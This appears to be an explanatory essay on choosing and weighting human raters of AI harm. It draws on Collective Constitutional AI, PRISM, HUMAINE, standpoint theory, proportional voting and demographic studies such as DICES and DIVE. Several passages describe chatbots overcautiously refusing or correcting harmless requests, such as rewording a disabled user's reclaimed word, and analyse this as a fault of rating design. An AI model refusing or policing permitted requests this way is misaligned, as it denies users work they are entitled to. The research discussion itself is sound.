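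Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make a careful version of this case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They expect methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision, to produce a fairer system, wider acceptance, and more accurate feedback on questions of truthfulness. The improved accuracy helps only with harms that depend on facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous.

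Conitzer and colleagues also suggest ways to choose whom to ask. A developer would first define the stakeholder population, meaning everyone the system will affect, and then look for a smaller group whose feedback would produce nearly the same model as everyone's would. It could borrow methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or use stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples from each. Alternatively, stakeholders could elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it in turn. Small children would need somebody to speak for them. They contrast these methods with the usual practice of hiring people through Mechanical Turk, Upwork and similar services.

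### Asking the public for rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the fullest attempt to let a public write the rules, a joint project between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but could not match on race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data.

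Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

They did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

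score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The cut-off was 0.723. Suppose the first group is twice the size of the second. A statement with 98% support in the first and 70% in the second has 89% support overall, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, although fewer people agree with it. This scoring gives a large dissenting bloc something close to a veto. A minority that makes up 1% of the sample gets no such protection unless its members dominate one of the clusters.

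The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions ("Choose the response that...") and used Constitutional AI to train a model on them. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's standard principles. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

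The resulting models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters who talked to both found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale (a rating system from chess), which means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's hard to be sure which model did better.

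The public model's answers to opinion polls were less like the American public's than the standard model's were, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with its principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to follow rules they approve of without wanting it to share their views, and a survey of their views wouldn't show this.

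The project shows that a developer can use a public vote to produce a working model. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, since Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed the principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. An AI grader, rather than the public, judged the outputs used in training, and it had as much discretion as any other grader.

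OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company inferred changes to its rules from people's rankings of AI replies. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

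People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The public is also divided on these subjects, and the 80% average doesn't show whether the same kinds of people repeatedly disagreed with the model. The comparison also depends on the model itself, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

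OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest after internal review. It kept the final decision because participants judged replies one prompt at a time, so someone might approve of erotica without considering children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without considering the effect of millions of copies. Participants had no vote on the outcome, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them. It concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. *Our approach to the model spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which OpenAI is investing.

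### Asking the public for ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) is the most detailed study of pooled ratings. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. In late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Most had six conversations, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made a reply good.

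Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate different choices of rater. They let a small group pick the model it rated highest on average, then measured how much everyone else liked that model. Groups of 10 were more likely to pick a poor model than groups of 100. Groups drawn only from men tended to leave everyone else worse off. These results fairly directly support using large, representative samples.

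In the American data, however, a group of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100, judging by the average rating. Non-white participants did worse under that arrangement, but the average still rose because it counts the majority's gain and the minority's loss on the same scale. Someone who wants a representative sample for fairness therefore can't rely on the average to show whether it has worked.

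No model suited everyone. When the most popular model appeared alongside three others, Americans chose it at most 45% of the time. Picking at random would give 25%, so it was a real favourite, but they chose another model more than half the time. The models are long out of date, and the ratings cover everything people like or dislike in a reply, not just harm.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in a project called HUMAINE. All three work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once and compared them. The researchers used a statistical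 model to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, and to weight the results to match the census.

In HUMAINE, age divided people's ratings most. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. HUMAINE only ranks finished models, but a reward model trained on the same ratings would get conflicting signals from different groups.

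When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. Participants chose their own topics, and a conversation about holiday plans probably gives them little basis for judging safety or ethics. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. The reasons raters gave for everyday preferences mostly concerned direct and helpful answers, while PRISM's participants wrote about safety and fairness much more often when asked how AI should behave in general. The two sets of comments came from different people doing different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer could collect many ordinary ratings from a perfectly representative sample and learn very little about what the public thinks is harmful.

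### What a representative sample leaves open

A sample can only represent a population that somebody has already chosen, and random selection can't make that choice. Huang and colleagues chose American adults who had heard of generative AI. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. PRISM reached many more countries, but its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. A company might reasonably choose to sample its users, the citizens of each country where it operates, or everyone its model could affect. These groups would probably disagree about blasphemy, for instance.

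Random sampling can also misrepresent the views of small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and a developer draws 1,000 raters at random. The sample will contain 10 members of the group on average, though anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. If 70% of the group considers an output harmful, the figure among ten members could easily be 40% or 100%.

That assumes all 1,000 raters see the output. In real preference data, an output may get five raters or only one. With five, the chance that at least one belongs to a 1% group is about 5%. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, each surviving statement received at most about 139 votes on average, so a 1% group would have cast one or two.

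Stratified sampling solves part of this. A developer could recruit 200 members of the group instead of 10, which would cut the margin of error on their views from about 28 percentage points to about 6. But if the developer then weights the results to match the population, as HUMAINE does, the group again counts for 1% of the total, so even a unanimous verdict from its members can move the pooled figure by only one point. The developer also has to know which groups to recruit. HUMAINE has no separate group for disabled people, so it can't show what deaf participants thought.

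Even a perfect sample doesn't dictate a result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example that could describe 23 raters ranking three replies:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

One method awards two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Another eliminates the reply with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers its votes to those raters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method compares the replies two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B wins. All three methods are respectable and treat every rater equally, so the developer who picks one has a good deal of power over close decisions.

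Finally, an equal say may not be fair when people have unequal amounts at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Giving each person one vote puts the same weight on the claim of a hearing person, who loses very little by giving up a joke, as on that of a deaf person who keeps encountering the joke at work and may have a serious complaint.

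A defender of the representative public can reply that equal votes can still produce rules that take unequal harm into account. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Participants chose a principle for an AI system either knowing or not knowing their own position. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose principles that put the worst-off first, mainly because they thought more about fairness. So an ordinary public may well vote to protect a minority if people vote without knowing their own position. Preference data doesn't meet that condition, though, because nearly everyone who rates joke A knows that it isn't about them.

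## The case for giving more weight to the people harmed

If most raters have nothing at stake in a joke, an obvious remedy is to give more say to the people who do. That can mean several things, which an invented example helps to separate. A wheelchair user in Glasgow asks a chatbot, in Scots, to write an invitation to a night out for her "and the other crips". "Crip" is an old insult that some disabled people now use with pride to describe themselves. Reply A is an invitation in Scots that keeps the word. Reply B is in standard English, changes "crips" to "people with disabilities" and adds that some people find the original word hurtful. A rater who isn't disabled and doesn't know Scots will probably mark A as the more harmful reply.

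| Kind of say | What disabled people could do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the developer what they think, and leave it to decide |
| Extra weight | Have each of their ratings count as several |
| Veto | Block a reply, but not require a different one |
| Control over the categories | Decide what the guidelines and the rating form treat as harm |

Suppose 100 people compare the replies, and ten of them are disabled. Nine of the ten prefer reply A, as do 30 of the other 90, so B wins by 61 to 39. Consulting the disabled people changes that result only if the developer acts on what they say. If each disabled person's choice counts five times, A wins by 75 to 65. A veto could rule out reply B, but the chatbot might then refuse to write the invitation at all. Control over the categories takes effect before people compare the replies. If the form listed "corrects the user's word for herself"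 as a harm, all 100 people would look for it.

### What the targets may know

One argument for giving disabled people more say is that they know things other raters don't. It draws on standpoint theory, an account of how people's social position affects what they can find out. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) traces the theory to Hegel, who argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and his followers made a similar claim about workers, and feminist thinkers adapted it in the 1970s.

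Harding starts from the idea that people's daily activities limit what they notice. In an example she borrows from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the cleaning and caring, and the better they do it, the less the men who benefit recognise it as work.

She adds that when scientists repeat each other's experiments, values that differ between them tend to show up as differences in the results, but values they all share don't, because nothing in the method would expose them. The same is true of raters. A hundred people who have never heard "crip" used affectionately will agree that it is an insult, and their agreement will look like good data. To expose the assumption they share, somebody has to start from the lives of people outside the group.

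In *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, Wylie and Sismondo (2015) describe an "inversion" thesis, that people whom others discount as knowers may be better placed to understand social relations. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, helps to explain why they are discounted. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to describe their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

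Both kinds of injustice Fricker describes have rough counterparts in rating. A screening test like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, which rewarded agreement with its researchers, could mark a disabled candidate wrong for rating reply A harmless. This can happen without prejudice, so it isn't quite what Fricker meant, but the candidate's knowledge is still missing from the data. A form that asks only about slurs also gives her no way to report that reply B treated the word she uses for herself as offensive.

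This is a good argument for giving the people harmed control over the categories, but a weaker one for giving them extra votes. Harding writes that marginalised lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". They are a necessary but not sufficient starting point for objective research, and the answers may lie elsewhere, such as in the conduct of policymakers. She also points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. Outsiders can do the thinking if they start from marginalised lives. Once disabled people have helped to write guidelines on reclaimed words, a rater who isn't disabled may apply them well.

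Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviews 210 safety tests for AI. They recommend that test makers state whose values inform the judgements of harm and ask affected communities whether the scenarios match harms that people actually experience. They also want to preserve disagreement between groups, because a majority vote can mismeasure harm for those most exposed to it. Their evidence includes a finding that men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did. This shows that the label depends on who supplies it, but not which group is right, since the women may have noticed more or simply set a lower threshold.

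Yu and colleagues also built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. A language model scored the replies and agreed exactly with expert judgements on 77% of 30 sampled items. Its errors were mostly on items where the expert had inferred a meaning beneath the explicit wording. Insiders are supposed to be good at this kind of inference, but here an expert did it. The people with the most at stake are sometimes the wrong people to do the labelling, since few developers would want to ask teenagers in a crisis to rate replies about suicide.

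Lived experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. A disabled Londoner may misunderstand Scots, and people sometimes believe stereotypes about their own group. *Why Standpoint Matters* responds to this objection by saying it isn't clear that any advocate of standpoint theory as a theory of knowledge ever claimed that oppressed people are automatically right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* says only that certain social positions "can become" sites of epistemic privilege.

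That is a fair defence of the theory, but in practice a recruiter who asks candidates whether they are disabled won't learn whether they know how people in Glasgow use "crip". A developer that wants this knowledge would do better to test for it, using examples that local people have explained, than to assume that everyone who says yes has it.

### When protection silences the people it protects

People who have had "crip" shouted at them in the street have good reason to flag it. But if their labels count several times over, the model may learn to avoid the word everywhere. The woman in Glasgow would then get reply B, which is worse for her, although she is one of the people the extra weight was meant to protect.

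Earlier chatbots often met a risky subject with a canned offer to talk about something else. In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) warned that such blanket evasions could also block harmless conversations about race or gender, and so exclude the minorities who want to have them. Their dataset therefore labels what a chatbot should do next instead of whether a subject is unsafe. Three raters read each conversation and decided whether it was casual, called for a cautious response, or needed help from a human.

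The chatbots are obsolete, but changing the question is still a good answer to the objection. Most disabled people may well say yes if asked whether "crip" is a slur. If asked what a chatbot should do when a wheelchair user wants the word in an invitation to her friends, some of the same people will probably say it should write the invitation. Raters also need to be able to mark a reply down for blocking or correcting something harmless. Otherwise, giving more weight to the people harmed can only push the model towards caution.

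That fault is inherent in a veto, especially if any one person can use it. Suppose ten disabled raters read reply A, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is about 65%, even though on average nine in ten have no complaint.

### A say in proportion to the stake

A disabled rater might deserve more say even if she knows no more about the word than anyone else, because she has to live with the result. Political philosophers call the basic idea the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, describe personal autonomy as its widely recognised moral foundation. By itself, the principle gives disabled people a vote, along with everyone else the chatbot affects. An argument for giving them extra votes also needs the premise that people with more at stake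 should have more say.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend this principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They define a person's stake as the difference the decision makes to that person's interests, meaning how well their life goes. Neither strong feelings about an issue nor a good education is enough to earn someone extra votes. Where stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, everyone should have an equal vote. But where stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal votes are disrespectful because they put people at the mercy of others whom the decision barely affects.

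They support this with a theorem about voting. Write I for how well a person's interests fare under a reply, and let f be a concave function, meaning one that rises more slowly as I grows, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. For each pair of replies, each person gets a voting weight of

weight = |f(I under reply A) − f(I under reply B)|

and votes for the reply that is better for them. The winner is always the reply with the higher total of f(I). The proof is short. Each vote weighs exactly as much as the voter stands to gain or lose, so counting the votes amounts to adding up the gains and losses.

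Suppose the developer must choose reply A or reply B as its policy for all such requests. Let f be the square root, and measure people's interests on an invented scale from 0 to 100. Ten disabled people are at 9 under reply A and 4 under reply B, so each has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1. Ninety other people slightly dislike the word. They are at 81 under A and 81.9 under B, so each has a weight of about 0.05. Reply A gets 10 and reply B about 4.5, so A wins although 90 of the 100 people prefer B. Without the square root, B would win by 81 to 50. The result therefore depends on both how much each person stands to lose and how much priority the developer gives to people who are worse off.

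The theorem suits preference data fairly well because it works on one pair of options at a time. A disabled rater would get extra weight on this invitation but not on a soup recipe. The theorem also rules out the circular majorities that equal votes can produce, because the weighted votes rank every reply by a single total.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that votes are needed even when these weights can be calculated, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they would choose. The developer in the example is in roughly this position. A rule about "crip" plainly matters most to disabled people, but it isn't obvious whether they want the chatbot to use the word.

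Proportional say usually means extra weight, but it can mean full control. If a decision affects only one person, she has the entire stake and should make it alone, which is how Brighouse and Fleurbaey account for individual rights. A private invitation is close to this case, so there is a good case for letting the woman in Glasgow choose her own words. A policy on writing jokes about "crips" for strangers affects disabled people generally, so a weighted vote makes more sense there.

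Stakes are hard to measure in practice, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a guideline, not an exact formula. Angell and Huseby think this way of weighting votes faces serious objections and propose a rival criterion, also based on proportionality. So philosophers who take the all-affected principle seriously haven't settled how to turn a stake into a number of votes. A developer would probably use group membership as a rough substitute, which gives the same extra weight to a disabled person who never hears the word and to one who hears it every day.

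Some harms also fall on everyone. Instructions for making a dangerous virus threaten the whole population, so no group can claim extra votes as the target. The principle would then give everyone an equal vote, which would be a poor way to judge microbiology. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept in a footnote that the better informed may have more power where everybody has the same interests and people differ only in what they know. On that view, microbiologists can decide about the virus instructions.

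Extra weight also protects a united minority much better than a divided one. Suppose three of the ten disabled people want the chatbot to avoid "crip", perhaps because they have only ever heard it as an insult. Reply A's total falls to 7 and reply B's rises to 7.5, so B wins even though seven of the ten people with the most at stake prefer A. By the theorem's logic this is the right result, because the three dissenters have real stakes too.

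Harding expects this kind of conflict. She says that there is no typical woman's life to start from, and that different women's lives are in some respects opposed to one another. Her answer is to learn from all of them, which works when the aim is to find new questions, since two disabled people who disagree about "crip" will raise more questions than one person would. It is less useful to a developer who needs one label for reply A.

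### Correcting a pool that already leans

Another argument for extra weight is that no rater pool is neutral. Companies choose the raters and write the instructions, so their own outlook, and that of people like them, already counts for more than its share. On this view, giving extra weight to disabled people would correct an existing bias.

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that fine-tuning mostly reflects the preferences of a narrow group and imposes them on a very wide range of users. It also reduces the variety of a model's outputs, which strengthens the group's influence. In their view, models demean or leave out some communities because of whose preferences developers have aligned them with, so aligning them better with the same people won't help. Reply B is a small example, because it treats standard English as neutral and Scots as something to tidy up,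 although standard English is also the dialect of a particular group.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article for *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They asked for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Their argument supports paying attention to who bears the harm, but it doesn't establish how much power anyone should have. According to a Stanford Ethics in Society account of a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, community advocacy groups may bring significant knowledge, but their precise role in developing AI remains an open question.

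People who share the complaint about power can also disagree about the remedy. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Taiwan's former digital minister objects that those most affected by AI have almost no voice in shaping it. But the article's main example is a 2024 meeting of 447 citizens who mirrored Taiwan's population as a whole and discussed, in groups of ten, what to do about scam advertisements. The article also favours training that rewards a model for outputs that people with opposing views find reasonable. Under that rule, disabled people could keep "crip" only if those who dislike the word came to accept its use.

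Correcting a bias also justifies only a limited amount of extra weight. If disabled people make up 2% of the raters and 10% of the users, counting each of their ratings about 5.4 times gives them 10% of the total weight. Any more would overrepresent them, and a defender would have to justify it by appealing to their knowledge or to what they have at stake. As an argument about ratings, the complaint about power therefore supports only a representative sample.

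Peter and Devlin would reply that ratings are only a small part of a company's power, because the company still decides what to ask, how to use the answers and which model to release. They class most efforts to include more people as consultation, and report that after the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. They argue that inclusion on a company's terms can't take power away from the company, and they would sometimes give communities ownership instead.

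Their example is a video game whose characters speak through a language model. A community trains a small add-on, a file of changes to a shared model, so that characters from that community talk the way its members want. It then licenses the add-on to game studios and can withdraw the licence if it dislikes a storyline. Peter and Devlin cite a Māori community that developed data about itself and licensed it on its own terms. Disabled people in Glasgow could license a character who calls herself a crip, and refuse the licence to a studio that wanted players to laugh at her. Members who hate the word could train a version without it. This would give the community control over the categories and a veto that a studio couldn't easily ignore.

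The proposal is still hypothetical, and Peter and Devlin don't recommend it everywhere. For a chatbot that advises voters, they prefer central oversight and an agreed standard, because separate models for each party could create echo chambers. A general chatbot has a similar difficulty when it knows nothing about the user. It needs some default, and disabled people who disagree about "crip" can't all have the one they want.

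Community ownership also needs money and technical skill that many groups lack, and it could protect a group that uses its own values to justify oppression. Peter and Devlin say that communities advocating violence against others should arguably not get a platform, and that studios may need to moderate what their characters say. That limit is sensible, but it gives the studio back some of the power that the licence was supposed to take away. Someone also has to sign the licence on the community's behalf, and disabled people in Glasgow have never elected anyone to do so.

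## How far groups of raters differ about harm

The choice of raters matters because people judge harm differently. Researchers have shown the same outputs to large, mixed groups of people and found that demographic groups differ, sometimes by enough to reverse a majority verdict. But members of the same group disagree with one another nearly as often as they disagree with outsiders.

### One conversation about a lynching tree

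Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans judge the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. They aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latine (a gender-neutral form of "Latino") and White raters in each of three age groups. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Dropping people who never vary their answer is a slight problem, because someone who sincerely thinks a chatbot's words can't hurt anyone would also give every conversation the same label.

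Each rater in DICES answered 16 questions about a reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who clicked "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions would call about 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶), so some of the disagreement between raters is probably noise.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, pick out one conversation in which real disagreement seems more likely. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user gets back. Of 96 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 safe. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

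Suppose a pool contains only these two groups, and b is the share of Black raters. Then

expected share saying "unsafe" = 0.36 × (1 − b) + 0.70 × b

which passes 50% when b is 0.14/0.34, or about 41%. A developer whose pool was 35% Black would expect a majority for "safe", and one whose pool was 45% Black would expect a majority for "unsafe", although no individual had changed their mind.

With a panel of three, the result also depends on the luck of the draw:

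| Panel | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Three White raters | 30% |
| Two White, one Black | 45% |
| One White, two Black | 64% |
| Three Black raters | 78% |

Hiring more raters from the same group would make things worse, because panels from different groups would each look very reliable while reaching opposite verdicts. At those rates, a panel of 101 White raters would call the reply unsafe less than 1% of the time, and a panel of 101 Black raters would do so more than 99% of the time.

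On this conversation, the White raters were the unusual group. The figures imply that 36 of the 61 "unsafe" verdicts came from raters who were neither Black nor White. DICES has 56 such raters, so at least 64% of them called the reply unsafe, which is close to the figure for Black raters.

Raters' expertise matters as well as their race. Trust-and-safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Choosing between experts and a crowd therefore changes about a third of the labels, so developers have reason to consider that choice as well as the crowd's racial mix.

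### Could the gaps be luck?

Homan and colleagues chose the lynching conversation because the gap was wide. With groups of about 25 people, a 34-point gap would probably appear by chance on several of the 350 conversations even if race made no difference, so a fair test has to use all of the conversations together.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduces the group association index, which compares how well members of a group agree with each other and with outsiders. The index divides Krippendorff's alpha for the group's members by a similar figure for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher index means that the group has something like a shared view.

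To test whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffle the demographic details among the raters, leave the verdicts unchanged, and recalculate the index, repeating this many times. If the real index is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Many ordinary tests would treat the 36,400 verdicts in DICES as independent, even though each of the 104 raters supplied 350 of them. Shuffling avoids that mistake because it keeps each rater's verdicts together.

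Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters had a significant index, at 1.14. The larger effects appeared when Prabhakaran and colleagues combined race with gender:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
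| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All five indices were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only the one for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole pool of raters.

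There were only nine White men, though. The shuffling shows that they agreed with each other more than nine people picked at random from this pool usually would, but nine White men recruited somewhere else might not agree as much.

Which group's raters agree most with each other depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but among White raters when measured by the share who picked their group's most popular answer. Alpha discounts chance agreement, which is more common in a group that calls most things safe.

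### Race and gender together

Homan and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of measuring agreement, they tried to explain each verdict with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of individual people and of the groups they belong to at the same time. In simplified form,

tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + this rater's strictness + this conversation's riskiness + effects of race, gender, age, education and round of data collection

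If two of the nine Asian women in DICES were extremely lenient, a simple comparison of averages would make Asian women in general look lenient. The multilevel model can attribute the leniency to those two people. It is also Bayesian, so it starts with loose assumptions about the size of each effect, updates them with the data, and gives a range of plausible values for every estimate. The researchers fitted it to 101,286 verdicts, including those from a second DICES set of 990 conversations that people in India and the United States rated.

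They then let the effect of gender vary by ethnic group. Studying such combinations goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for the way that combined social identities can produce new forms of oppression. Women reported more safety risks than men among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. Averaging across ethnic groups would show a modest gender difference and hide this reversal. A developer who balances a pool by race and separately by gender can still end up with hardly any East Asian women.

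In Homan and colleagues' model, younger raters were also more likely to say "unsafe", although Prabhakaran and colleagues had found no significant effect of age. The two results are compatible because young people can be slightly stricter than older people on average and still disagree with each other about which conversations are unsafe. The model captures only the difference in average strictness.

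Some of the other findings are harder to interpret. Nearly all of the South Asian raters lived in India, so the comparison with White raters mixes ethnicity with nationality. South Asian women may also have lacked the cultural background for some of the conversations on which they differed most from everyone else. A short explanatory note might remove that difference in knowledge.

Estimates for very small groups are highly uncertain. Homan and colleagues report, as one of their striking results, that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call a reply unsafe. But there were only ten Indigenous raters in total, and the plausible range ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the group could be slightly more lenient than White raters or far stricter.

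Homan and colleagues acknowledge that adding combinations of race with other characteristics left the model's predictive power roughly unchanged. The combinations help us understand group averages but do little to predict what a particular person will say.

### Countries and moral values

DICES covers two countries, while *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues, covers 21, grouped into eight regions. Its 4,309 participants each rated how offensive 40 social media comments were and filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

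People in some regions were significantly more sensitive to offensive language than people in others, even after the researchers controlled for gender, age and social status. Giving participants a definition of "offensive" didn't remove the differences. In a hate-speech experiment, Röttger and colleagues also found that a short definition didn't increase agreement among raters.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran their shuffling test on the same data. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, with the highest values in sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). The exceptions were the group containing China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (1.00) and the group containing India and Singapore (1.04). Japan and Vietnam probably don't share one view of what is offensive, so the low figure for their region may reflect how the researchers grouped the countries.

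Region was a fairly rough guide to participants' ratings. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that differences in moral concerns, especially care and purity, explained part of the differences between regions. A participant's own moral concerns also influenced their ratings more than the typical concerns of their country did. A Ghanaian and a German who both care a lot about purity may judge a crude comment more similarly than two Germans who differ in how much they care about it.

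Recruiting raters by their values instead of their nationality would probably make their labels easier to predict, but it would also make the result easier to rig. A developer who hires people with high scores for purity has a pretty good idea of what they will say about a sexual joke, while one who hires Nigerians doesn't know in advance.

The study may understate national differences, because all the participants worked in English and said they read and wrote it well, and such people are probably more alike across countries than other people in those countries are. But the researchers chose half of the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement, which makes people look more divided than they would be over ordinary text. The comments also came from people, not chatbots. Ali and colleagues studied whether national differences persist after fine-tuning, using raters in the United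 States and Germany.

### Harmful pictures

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this work to image models. They built the DIVE dataset from 1,000 pictures, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Their 637 raters, all in Britain or the United States, belonged to 30 groups defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Between 20 and 30 people rated each picture from 0 to 4, first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

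When a randomly chosen woman and man from otherwise similar groups judged pictures on the same topic, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score for harm to herself, where 50% would mean no difference. Black raters had a 57% chance of scoring higher than White raters, and the youngest raters had a 50.3% chance of scoring higher than the oldest. All three differences were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 responses even very small differences can be, and the age difference is too small to matter in practice.

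The wording of the question changed the size of the gaps. When people judged harm to themselves, the average score was 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among White raters. When they judged harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap fell by more than half. White raters often seem to have realised that a picture would bother other people even when it didn't bother them personally. A developer who asks "How harmful would others find this?" will therefore collect labels that depend less on who is answering. It is less clear whether those labels are better, because they rest partly on guesses about other people.

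Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how often a change of raters would change the verdict. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and counted the pictures on which the panels gave opposite verdicts in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 pictures in DIVE that might show bias, panels of Black, Latine or South Asian raters flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that panels of other people passed. The collection was chosen to favour disputed pictures. The groups don't disagree about everything, but they differ enough to matter to the people in those pictures.

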